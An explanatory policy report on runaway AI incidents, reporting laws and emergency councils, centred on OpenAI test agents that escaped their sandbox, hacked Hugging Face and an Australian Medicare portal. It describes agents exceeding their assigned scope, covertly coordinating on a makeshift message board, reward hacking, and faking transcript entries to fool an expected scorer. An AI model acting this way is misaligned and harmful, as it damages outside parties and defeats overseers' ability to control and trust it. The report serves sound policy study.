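# Emergency councils, investigations and liability after a runaway AI incident

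## What a runaway AI incident is, and the three tasks that follow

A runaway AI incident is an event in which an AI system acts outside the control of its developer or operator and causes or threatens harm to others. The systems involved are mostly AI agents, which are programs built around a language model that can run commands, browse the web and use other software without a person approving each step. After such an event, public authorities have three tasks: make sure someone stops the harm, find out what happened, and settle who pays for the losses. Governments have long had bodies that do this work after air crashes, nuclear accidents, epidemics, financial crises and oil spills. The equivalents for AI exist mostly as proposals and bills, many from 2025 and 2026.

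Those proposals can now be tested against one real incident. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

### Misuse, software failure and hacking

In a runaway AI incident, an AI system causes harm that nobody instructed it to cause. OpenAI described its agents' conduct as "dangerous actions that no human directed", a phrase quoted in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026). In a case of misuse, a person directs the system toward the harm. A criminal who has a model write ransomware is in control of it, for example, and investigators look for the criminal. The two can overlap. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out that people could also cause a loss of control on purpose, by releasing a highly autonomous system. A person would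 then have started the event, but nobody could steer it afterwards.

An ordinary software failure comes from a fault in the code, and the program repeats the error until an engineer repairs it. An agent, by contrast, can try another method when one is blocked. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) describe a case near the border between a software failure and a runaway incident. In December 2025 a coding agent at Amazon Web Services, the cloud computing company, had a routine bug to fix. It chose to delete and rebuild the live system, and the service was down for 13 hours. Bollinger and colleagues treat this as one way loss of control could emerge. But by their own description the system "was working as designed" and did not bypass any barrier, so the case is closer to a software failure than the Hugging Face breach is.

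A runaway AI incident is hardest to distinguish from a conventional cyberattack, because the techniques are the same. According to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, a commentary from a group that monitors attacks on the internet, only the operator's speed and autonomy are new. The victim may see no difference. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, it knew that an autonomous agent system had carried out the intrusion, but not which model powered the agents. It could not say whether a criminal had stripped the safeguards from a commercial model or used a freely downloadable one. As late as July 20, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) presented the story as an early case of AI-led hacking and did not implicate an AI developer. Responders will therefore often have to act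 before they know which kind of event they face. Once they know, the difference matters because a runaway system has an operator with logs, an off switch and a public address.

### Degrees of loss of control

Loss of control is the state in which those responsible for an AI system cannot reliably direct, correct or stop it. It comes in degrees, and the most developed scale is that of Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, from the safety organisation Apollo Research. They took 12 concrete scenarios from the literature and placed them on two axes. Severity measures how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence measures how hard it is to interrupt the harm. The scale that results has three degrees:

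- **Deviation** covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are fairly easy to contain.
- **Bounded loss of control** covers events that do great damage and are difficult to contain, though containment remains possible at a price.
- **Strict loss of control** covers events of maximum severity and permanence, such as human extinction.

Stix and colleagues separate the first two degrees with the economic threshold that the US Department of Homeland Security and other agencies use to identify national-level events. They warn that none of the boundaries is exact. The middle category is also very wide, covering nearly everything between a nuisance and the end of humanity, and so nearly everything for which a government would want an emergency plan.

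Other definitions set a single threshold, but they differ on where it lies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment for policymakers, reserves the term for scenarios in which nobody controls the AI systems any longer and regaining control would be "extremely costly or impossible". According to the report, experts disagree widely about how likely such scenarios are. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, adopts this definition because it confines emergency planning to catastrophes. He divides the recoverable scenarios into adversarial ones, where a system works against human control, and accidental ones, where people lose control because they depend on AI or because many systems interact too fast for anyone to intervene.

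A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, quoted by Stix and colleagues, is at the other end. Its definition covers a system that behaves contrary to its instructions, operates beyond its intended scope or subverts oversight. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) falls in between, drawing the line where developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour.

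The choice of definition affects which incidents a law would cover. The Hugging Face breach was a loss of control under the senators' wording but not under the international report's, because OpenAI shut the agents down within days of recognising what they had done. It would count as deviation on the scale of Stix and colleagues. A law using the narrow definition would not have covered the breach, while one using the broad definition would cover many test failures that never leave the laboratory.

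### The Hugging Face breach, May to August 2026

Two documents from August 26, 2026 give the fullest account. OpenAI set out its findings in the 37-page *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) wrote the other, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which runs to 91 pages according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). They come from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI, and worked on OpenAI's premises for six days within a scope agreed with the company.

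The agents were assigned ExploitGym, a standard test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a piece of software and capture a "flag", a secret string that proves success. It was told to use only one intended vulnerability and warned that any other approach would fail. OpenAI had switched off the filters that stop its public models from hacking, to measure the agents' full ability. The agents ran in sandboxes, isolated environments without direct access to the internet, but they could fetch software packages through Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI hosted internally. They escaped through that store.

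The trouble began in training, two months before the breach. On May 8 an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not reach. It tried to make Artifactory fetch them from the internet. The attempt failed, but the agent left a file in Artifactory. On May 12 another agent, which needed a protein database file, left a note there: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day other agents found such notes and added their own, using Artifactory as a message board. By May 26 agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. An internal OpenAI team noticed some of this at about the same time.

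More warnings followed. On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to an evaluation whose agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On July 4, the agents' traffic caused an Artifactory outage. OpenAI took the service offline on July 5, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaws it had found. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7. According to OpenAI, the leaders of incident response did not then know of the board or grasp the significance of the agents' communication, although responders had identified the board on June 27. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company had missed or failed to act on several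 warnings.

On July 8, a day after the restart, agents were using the board again, now by writing messages into folder names. Wijk and colleagues count roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on it up to July 13. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model sold to the public. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. The benchmark authors estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the intended vulnerability.

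Within hours, the agents had worked out how to compute the flags without solving the challenges. They had also read the published ExploitGym paper, and their logged reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. No such check existed, but much of what the agents did next was meant to fool it. They looked for ways to alter their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues reviewed contain small faked entries.

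The search for clues about the scorer led to Hugging Face:

- **July 9.** An agent got past OpenAI's network controls through Artifactory and reached the public internet.
- **July 10.** An agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the board.
- **July 11.** An agent uploaded a malicious dataset that made a Hugging Face server disclose its own files. By the afternoon agents were running commands on the company's servers.
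- **July 12.** Less than 13 hours after running their first code there, agents held administrative access across several clusters of machines.
- **July 13.** Agents altered a private source code repository. The change never reached the live product.

About 700 agents took part. They ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers, downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts and internal messaging. Activity had begun to fall on the morning of July 12. Wijk and colleagues attribute this to many agents' runs ending, including those of all the coordinators they identified, and to the agents finding nothing useful about the scorer.

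Hugging Face noticed the attack first, through its AI-assisted monitoring. It closed the entry points, rebuilt the affected machines and told law enforcement. Its staff tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests, so the staff used an open model on their own machines. On July 17, a day after the public disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

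OpenAI learned of its part almost by accident. On July 19, a monitoring tool picked up agents attacking OpenAI's internal systems. Responders found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had left on an outside service, and on July 20 they asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its clean-up, and its investigators had come across the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server. By then, nine days had passed since agents first ran code on Hugging Face's machines.

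OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs and began cutting off network access. By July 23, its staff reported that every workload on the research model's family had been shut down. On July 29, they found one more version of the model still running and shut it down too.

The public account changed as more details came out. On July 21, *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledged OpenAI's role and described the main model as "pre-release". A July 28 update called it a research prototype that OpenAI had never intended to release, and added that agents had also used accounts on four other services. In late July Hugging Face published a reconstruction of about 17,600 attacker actions. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces part of it. On August 5 OpenAI gave a talk at the Black Hat security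 conference. The programmer Simon Willison turned it into a timeline, and the events of May became widely known. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) marvels most at how OpenAI found out. The two long reports came three weeks after the talk.

Accounts differ on why the agents did it. Hugging Face concluded that they were trying to get the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that understanding the scorer mattered more, since the agents could already produce the flags. *Deviant Machines* (2026) describes the motive as contested but the attribution as undisputed.

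### "Rogue" and "loss of control"

Many news outlets wrote that the models had "gone rogue". Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objected the day after OpenAI's admission. In a post reported by Common Dreams, she argued that the terms "rogue" and "loss of human control" confuse autonomy with a faulty reward function, the signal that defines success for a model in training. She wrote that the system was on "a task it was directed and given access to do", and added that few people understand the limits of sandboxes. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Institute disagreed, arguing that no malicious person had used the AI as a tool, so "the AI itself was the attacker". Theo Bearman of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy called the incident a warning shot.

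The detailed reports, published five weeks after Khlaaf wrote, support much of her case. OpenAI had assigned the agents hacking tasks with the filters off. Impossible tasks and a wrong guess about the scorer explain most of what the agents did, and OpenAI itself classifies the behaviour as reward hacking, the well-known tendency of models to pursue a high score by unintended means. The reports give less support to the words "directed and given access". The instructions confined each agent to one vulnerability in one program. The agents reached the internet by exploiting flaws that OpenAI did not know about, and Wijk and colleagues found reasoning in the logs in which agents recognised that the attack on Hugging Face was out of scope. OpenAI conceded in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

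Much of the disagreement is about what "control" means. If losing control requires a machine with purposes of its own, Khlaaf is right that this case can be explained without one. If it means that the operator cannot reliably direct or stop the system, OpenAI had lost control from July 8 until at least July 19. It could have ended the runs on any of those days, but it did not know that it needed to. Public authorities can use the second definition without deciding whether models have purposes of their own.

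Calling an agent "rogue" need not shift blame from the company to the software, though some people also worry that it does. *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (2026) argues that even when an agent acts autonomously, its operator remains fully responsible for containing it, monitoring it, notifying others and repairing the damage.

### An invented case: the payments failure

The Hugging Face breach did limited damage, and the company behind it could afford to clean up. The next incident may do more damage, and the company responsible may be unable to pay for it. The following case, including its figures, is invented, and it puts more strain on every institution than the breach did.

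A company is running an unreleased model internally when the model reaches servers outside the company. Within six hours, payment systems have failed in three countries, and the company cannot tell whether copies of the model remain on machines it does not own. Losses eventually reach $30 billion. The company has $8 billion in cash and assets it can quickly sell, plus $1 billion of insurance. If all of that went toward the losses, $21 billion would remain unpaid.

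The payments case is bounded loss of control on the scale of Stix and colleagues, and it probably also meets the international report's "extremely costly" test. The uncertainty about copies is plausible, because even on its own premises OpenAI found a version of its research model still running six days after its staff had reported the whole family shut down. The two cases differ more in pace, since OpenAI needed nine days to connect its agents with the breach, while the harm in the payments case has crossed borders within six hours.

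### How the three tasks pull against each other

Stopping a system quickly can destroy the evidence of what it did, so someone has to think about preserving that evidence in the first hours. According to *Deviant Machines*, OpenAI rebuilt the package store after the outage of July 4, which erased the message board, though OpenAI had preserved the storage first. Later it deactivated and encrypted the research model. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant that Wijk and colleagues could not question the model behind most of the attack, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not either. Routine resets of the agents' environments had also removed small pieces from most of the transcripts. OpenAI did copy the contents of the new board on July 20, the day it began dismantling it, and that copy became a foundation of the outside analysis.

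Stopping a system also depends on investigating it, because without some investigation nobody can be sure that it has stopped. Gruetzemacher separates containment, which halts the harm, from neutralisation, which removes its source. He warns that lifting containment before neutralisation is finished puts everyone back where they started, and that a hostile system might leave dormant copies on scattered devices. Other material that a system leaves behind can also do harm, even if no copy remains. On July 19 agents running on a different OpenAI model found signing keys and code that the earlier agents had left in the package store, and used them to regain administrator rights. In the payments case, three governments would want their payment systems back immediately, when investigators had barely begun to work out whether that was safe.

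A shutdown can also add to the losses. Gruetzemacher's options for severe incidents include cutting off networks, computing centres and, at the extreme, electricity, and he expects such measures to do heavy damage themselves. Disconnecting a data centre to stop the model in the payments case would hurt firms that the model hadn't affected. If the developer expects to pay for that damage as well, it has a reason to wait longer before asking for help.

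The last conflict is between investigation and liability. The engineers who know most about an incident are also the people whose statements a claimant's lawyer would most want. An investigator would want to know who advised on June 27 that there was no need to stop the run, what information they had, and what would have changed their mind. In a lawsuit, the same answers could be used as proof of carelessness, so a company's lawyers would normally tell staff to say as little as possible.

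It is hard to judge how strongly this operated at OpenAI. The company published the June 27 episode itself, which is evidence against the worst version of the fear. It also brought in outside lawyers and describes CrowdStrike, the security firm that checked its findings, as one of the experts "retained to assist counsel". Companies often arrange breach investigations this way, partly because American law can shield work done for lawyers from disclosure in court. The arrangement does not show that OpenAI held anything back.

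The pressure to stay silent would be far greater in the payments case, where $30 billion would be at stake and the company could not survive paying it. The engineers might talk within days if they were promised confidentiality, but banks and shops seeking compensation would then have to prove the same facts by other means.

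## When an incident becomes an emergency: triggers and reporting deadlines

By June 27, two weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff knew that the agents were using the company's package store as a message board. Whether a company must report such an event to the authorities depends on the law's trigger, the condition that creates a duty to report or a power to act.

A reportable incident is one that the law requires a developer to disclose to a public authority. A near miss could have caused serious harm but did not, because of a safeguard or luck. An emergency is an incident so serious that an authority has to intervene before anyone has all the facts. When agents gained administrator rights over the package store on June 26, they had not yet harmed anyone outside OpenAI, so that was a near miss. The payments failure becomes an emergency within its first six hours.

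The threshold for reporting should be much lower than the threshold for intervening, because a first report takes some hours of staff time, whereas shutting down systems that other firms depend on can cost billions. If a legislature uses one threshold for both, officials will either hear about most events too late or gain emergency powers over minor faults.

### Near misses in other industries

Regulators of nuclear plants, aircraft and biological laboratories all collect reports of events that hurt nobody. Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, compared the American rules in these three fields and proposed a version for AI. In 2024, for example, a nuclear operator in Connecticut notified the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that a secondary containment system had been out of action for eight hours, although there was no sign of a meltdown.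 Airlines must report an in-flight fire or a crew member who is too ill to fly, even if the aircraft lands safely. Laboratories must report any genetically engineered organism that escapes containment, whether or not anyone falls ill. Nuclear operators have between 1 and 24 hours to report, depending on severity, laboratories have 24 hours, and airlines must report "immediately" after an accident.

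An operator can recognise these events without working out what might have happened next. AI has no comparable list of events. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, defines a serious AI hazard as an event that "could plausibly lead to" deaths, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or certain other harms. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a national reporting system that would start from the OECD's terms. Ortega objects that an incident team can't quickly judge what is plausible. For example, if a system is about to amplify an attack on a water treatment plant, the people on call may know nothing about water treatment and so be unable to judge what harm could follow.

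His alternative is for developers to do most of the thinking before they release a frontier system. They would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the system poses no unacceptable danger, with evidence for each specific claim. Any event that weakens one of the claims would be an incident, and the developer would have 24 hours to report it. If OpenAI had claimed in such a document that its sandboxes kept agents off the internet, the claim would have failed by May 26, when agents got out through a flaw in the package store. OpenAI would have had to report it without anyone estimating how much harm might follow.

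Ortega acknowledges two weaknesses in the proposal. A developer that makes fewer claims has fewer incidents to report, so a government agency would probably have to review each case before release. The proposal also covers only systems already available to the public. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write such cases for internal use too, and that use looks more urgent after July 2026.

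The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill in Congress, has an explicit near-miss clause. A developer would have to report an incident that was reasonably likely to happen and that only luck or an outsider's actions prevented, but not one that the developer's own safeguards stopped. This exemption keeps the number of reports down, but it also excludes cases where four safeguards failed and the fifth held, which a nuclear regulator would want to know about.

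### Definitions and deadlines compared

Two of the main American bills reached the House on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the breach. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, is a general oversight bill for frontier developers. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, mainly concerns the ability to shut systems down. Moran had introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act a month earlier. California already has a law, SB 53, and CounselStack reproduces its reporting section. New York has passed the RAISE Act, and the European Union has its AI Act, with a voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose models.

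Several of these measures refer to model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model elsewhere.

| Measure | What a developer must report | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Unauthorised access to weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control; deception of the developer that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | 72 hours; 24 hours to law enforcement if death or serious injury is imminent | In House committee |
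| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Sabotage of a shutdown; unintended conduct that causes 10 deaths or $100 million of economic damage; concealment from monitoring; loss of control. Structured testing is excluded | 15 days | In House committee |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) | Attempts to evade oversight or gain unauthorised access; theft of weights; certain dangerous capabilities; some near misses | 7 days, or sooner if serious harm is imminent or ongoing | Introduced June 2026 |
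| California's SB 53 | The same four events as the FRONTIER Act, but access to weights and loss of control count only if they cause death or injury | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents, a category modelled largely on California's | 72 hours | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for serious cyber breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for the rest | Act in force; code voluntary |
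| Ortega's proposal | Any event that weakens a claim in a national security case | 24 hours | Academic proposal |

The state laws may not survive in this form. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own incident-reporting duties on AI developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. In November, Trahan published a revised outline that would preserve state laws that are more protective than the federal one. No bill text had followed by November 26, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026). Lieu wanted the House to pass his own bill before the session ended in early January.

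The two July bills differ most in how they connect reports to emergencies. Three of the FRONTIER Act's four reporting triggers can apply when nobody has been harmed, but the Secretary of Commerce could restrict a model only in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The risk is imminent when it is "present or impending".

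The AI Kill Switch Act uses the same list of "covered incidents" for reporting and for emergency orders. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown or a milder measure only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred". Some covered incidents, such as concealment, involve no damage, so the Secretary could sometimes act before any losses. But a credible warning that a model was about to cause losses would not be enough. This fits badly with Lieu's complaint, in an article defending the bill, that the United States has "no defined risk thresholds" for AI emergencies. His example was June 12, when the Commerce Department had to improvise with export controls and two Anthropic models went offline.

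### Which laws would have covered the Hugging Face breach

The breach began inside a test, and most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model. Both facts matter for reporting, because legislators usually write reporting duties for products and try to exempt developers from reporting what a test was meant to provoke.

The FRONTIER Act would have covered the OpenAI incident because the bill applies to internal models and loss of control is a trigger on its own. Only the deception trigger excludes behaviour that an evaluation was designed to elicit. That exclusion might not have helped OpenAI, since ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, but the agents also faked entries in their transcripts to fool a scorer.

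The AI Kill Switch Act probably would not have covered the Hugging Face breach, although its sponsors cited the breach when they announced the bill. The bill covers only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". It also applies only to systems that a company offers to third parties and that earned at least $500 million in the previous year, which excludes the research model. Broadband Breakfast raised both doubts. The gap may exist because the bill was written before the breach became public. The posted draft is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed anything publicly, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026).

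The testing exclusion arguably does not cover the whole incident. The bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and an agent that is running commands on another company's servers has left any such environment. GPT-5.6 Sol, which powered the other agents, was also already on sale. A court might therefore accept that the Sol agents caused a covered incident once they were outside. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the evaluation was still under way. The bill lets the Secretary widen the definitions of covered companies and systems by regulation, but not the definition of a covered incident, so Congress would have to fix the testing exclusion.

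The AI Incident Reporting Act has a better exclusion. It exempts a developer from reporting only when an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour was the sole cause, the model was not in production, and the behaviour gave no sign that the model would act similarly in deployment. OpenAI could hardly have met the first condition, because nobody designed ExploitGym to elicit an attack on Hugging Face. However, the Secretary of Commerce would decide which models the law covers and might leave out research prototypes.

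California's SB 53 was the only American state law of this kind in force at the time, and New York's act had not yet taken effect. The breach injured nobody, so it would not have met SB 53's loss-of-control trigger. The transcript tampering might have met the deception trigger, but only if it demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk, which is arguable. The EU AI Act's duties apply to models on the EU market, which would include GPT-5.6 Sol but probably not the prototype, and lawyers could dispute whether the damage was serious enough. Ortega's proposal would also have covered only Sol.

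A law that covers the breach helps only if the reporting period starts early enough. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have 72 hours to report an incident after learning facts that support a "reasonable belief" that one has occurred. If OpenAI reached that point on July 20, its report would have been due on July 23, by which time it had already disclosed the incident publicly. If it reached that point on June 27, the report would have been due on June 30, eleven days before agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers. The law could have made a difference if the period started on the June date, but that date would be harder to enforce because the bill leaves "loss of control" undefined and OpenAI's on-call staff had concluded that the run could continue.

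Congress could borrow a definition from the AI Kill Switch Act, which covers a system that pursues an unintended goal, for example by altering safety restrictions without authorisation. Combined with the FRONTIER Act's coverage of internal testing, that definition would have made the events of June reportable. It would also produce many reports, because agents often test the limits of their sandboxes. A developer could also report fewer incidents by training models until they are no longer caught, even if they still misbehave.

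In the payments case, the AI Kill Switch Act as now worded would not apply, even with $30 billion of losses, because the model is unreleased and the company runs it internally. The FRONTIER Act would apply, but its 72-hour deadline would fall nearly three days after the payment systems failed. The faster 24-hour duty depends on an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, which a payments failure may not pose. Ortega would require notice "immediately" where possible, but even his outer limit of 24 hours is four times as long as the harm took to spread. Officials would almost certainly learn of the failure from the banks, but they would need the developer to tell them that one of its models was responsible. A telephone call in the first hour would be more useful for that than a written report on the third day.

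The emergency threshold also has a drafting problem. The FRONTIER Act counts damage to or loss of property, excluding falls in the value of shares. Much of the $30 billion might be lost sales and late wages, and lawyers could dispute at length whether those count as property. The AI Kill Switch Act uses the broader term "economic damages".

### The Medicare portal: a failure of notice

A less damaging case shows what can happen when no rule sets the deadline for reporting an incident or who must receive the report. Early on June 19, 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching government spending per person on skin medicines in the Australian state of Victoria. It failed to get unpublished data from one government institute and turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. There it found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It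 read program files and settings, listed other files and wrote a small test file. OpenAI says it found no evidence of access to patient records.

The Australian government did not notice. Documents that a minister tabled in parliament in November, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) turned into a timeline, show how slowly the news travelled:

- **August 12.** By this date, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs.
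- **September 10, 2.42 a.m.** OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. It used an inbox meant for security tip-offs from the public.
- **September 11, 2.12 p.m.** Staff found the message during a daily sweep of the inbox.
- **September 15.** Services Australia confirmed that the vulnerability was real. On the same day it told the Australian Signals Directorate, the intelligence agency responsible for cyber security, according to the Greek outlet Dnews' *Για πρώτη φορά πράκτορας Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης υποκλέπτει κυβερνητικά δεδομένα*.
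- **September 19.** Nine days after the email, the news had reached the prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute.

The wording of OpenAI's disclosure email was part of the problem. TechRadar's *OpenAI's AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful* reports that the email described "a security vulnerability identified during our review of OpenAI model activity", offered a briefing and signed off with "Best". OpenAI stated further down that its model had read the files, but a busy analyst who read only the opening could take the email for another unsolicited bug report from an outsider.

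Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public later in September and complained about the delay. He also said investigators would look at why government systems had failed to detect it, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports. On October 6, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee in Sydney that the company had held off contacting those affected until it knew more about what had happened, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). He called the response "not good enough" and said the company had learned to inform people even with partial information. He also agreed that without the email the breach might never have come to light.

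Kwon's explanation is believable, and it is the best argument for a statutory deadline, because a company that has just discovered something embarrassing can always find another fact to check before reporting it. To address this, the AI Incident Reporting Act would have regulators allow incomplete first reports, with supplements later. It would also bar the use of a report as evidence against the developer in court, removing one reason to wait.

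But a deadline would have removed only part of the delay. Of the 83 days between the intrusion and the email, 54 passed before OpenAI recorded the incident, and every deadline in the table runs from some form of awareness. Counting from August 12, a 72-hour rule would have required a report by August 15, and a 15-day rule by August 27. The strictest and most lenient American bills therefore differ by only 12 days, far less than the time OpenAI took to find out. A legislature that wants faster reporting also has to require monitoring, or at least regular searches of old logs. OpenAI told the committee that it had by then notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. It was spending over $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of records for more.

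Who receives the report also matters. Each of the American bills would have required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach to a federal department, and California's law sends reports to a state emergency office. None of the incident-reporting clauses in the bills or California's law requires a developer to tell the victim. Other laws may do so, for instance when personal data is exposed, but none was exposed here. Whether the US government should then have warned the Australian government is a diplomatic question. Australia could require foreign developers to report incidents to a staffed emergency line instead of a public inbox. Its government is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cyber incidents, and both OpenAI and Anthropic told the committee that they would welcome it.

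### Deciding when to act

Once a report arrives, officials have to decide whether to intervene, usually without knowing whether the threat is real. A simple cost-benefit rule helps to organise the decision. Let p be the probability that the threat is real, L the loss if it is and nobody intervenes, e the share of that loss that intervention would prevent, and C the cost of intervening. If officials do nothing, the expected loss is p × L. If they act, they pay C for certain and still expect to lose p × (1 − e) × L. Acting is cheaper when

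p × e × L > C, or equivalently p > C / (e × L).

In the payments case, the loss, L, is $30 billion. Suppose shutting down the affected computing centres costs $2 billion in lost business and would prevent half of the loss. The threshold is then 2 / (0.5 × 30), or about 13%, so officials should act even if they think the threat is probably a false alarm, provided they put the chance that it is real above 13%. If they wait until most of the damage is done, so that acting prevents only a tenth of the loss, the threshold rises to 2 / (0.1 × 30), or about 67%.

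Waiting for better evidence can therefore make the decision worse. Suppose officials put the probability at 20% in the first hours, when acting would save an expected $3 billion at a cost of $2 billion. They wait a day, during which investigators raise the probability to 60% but e falls to 0.1. The expected saving is now $1.8 billion, which is less than the cost, so acting is no longer worthwhile despite the stronger evidence. A cheaper partial measure, such as slowing a model down or cutting off some of its users, may be worth taking at a much lower probability, so officials should compare several options.

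The rule also shows why the decision can't rest with the developer alone. The company in the payments case can cover only $9 billion. If it is liable for everything, it would go bankrupt whether losses were $15 billion or $30 billion, so its shareholders gain nothing from an intervention that halves the damage.

Neither July bill attaches a probability to its emergency trigger. An official who thinks the danger is 15% likely might be able to act under the FRONTIER Act's "foreseeable and material risk" standard. The AI Kill Switch Act requires the Secretary to determine that an incident has already occurred, which suggests a threshold much closer to certainty, and by then e may be small.

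The formula counts only money, and deaths have no agreed monetary value. The bills imply one, though their sponsors don't present it that way. The FRONTIER Act treats 50 deaths or serious injuries like $1 billion, or $20 million a person, and the AI Kill Switch Act treats 10 deaths like $100 million, or $10 million each. If the payments failure also threatened 200 lives, valued at $10 million each, L would rise to $32 billion. The threshold would fall only from 13.3% to 12.5%, though few ministers would regard the two situations as nearly the same.

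The formula also gives the same weight to reversible and irreversible harm. Officials can usually restart a data centre that they shut down by mistake, but they may not be able to recover copies of a model that have spread across machines nobody can identify. The prospect of permanent harm is a reason to act at a lower probability than the formula suggests, although nobody has a convincing figure for how much lower. Some interventions also do permanent damage, for instance when the outage puts a small firm out of business.

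Repeated false alarms can also raise the threshold. An authority that acts whenever the probability reaches 15% will be wrong about 17 times in 20. On the figures above, each intervention is still worthwhile on its own. But companies that have been through several needless shutdowns may comply more slowly with the next order or build ways around it. If that lowers e from 0.5 to 0.4, the threshold rises to about 17%, and an intervention at 15% is no longer worthwhile.

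## Emergency councils: who meets, who leads and how they decide

An emergency council is a small group of officials and experts, named in advance, that meets within hours to assess an incident and coordinate the response. Governments already have such groups for floods, epidemics and cyberattacks. Several new bodies in Washington deal with AI, but the work they have announced is mostly advice, reports and briefings.

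### Assessing, advising, coordinating and deciding

A council can have up to four functions. In the payments case, assessing means working out whether copies of the model remain on outside machines. Advising means telling a minister how much of the loss closing a computing centre would prevent. Coordinating means making sure one team doesn't wipe the servers that another needs to examine. Deciding means choosing whether to close the centre.

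Britain separates advice from decisions. Ministers and senior officials meet in COBR, named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms, while a group of scientists called SAGE advises them. Similarly, the World Health Organization's emergency committee advises and its director-general decides. The separation protects the advice, because a scientist who expects to be blamed for a needless shutdown may play down the danger, and a minister who sits among the experts may steer them towards a convenient answer.

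But it takes time, because the experts have to agree on a text and pass it on. In the payments case the harm crosses borders within six hours, so experts and ministers would have to join the same call, with the experts giving their estimates before any minister speaks.

### Five existing bodies

| Body | Who convenes it | How fast | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| COBR (UK) | The Cabinet Office; the prime minister or another minister usually takes the chair | Within hours | The government's overall response, which departments carry out under their own legal powers |
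| Cyber Unified Coordination Group (US) | Senior national security officials, or two or more federal agencies that request it | Three days in the SolarWinds case | Nothing binding; each agency keeps its own powers |
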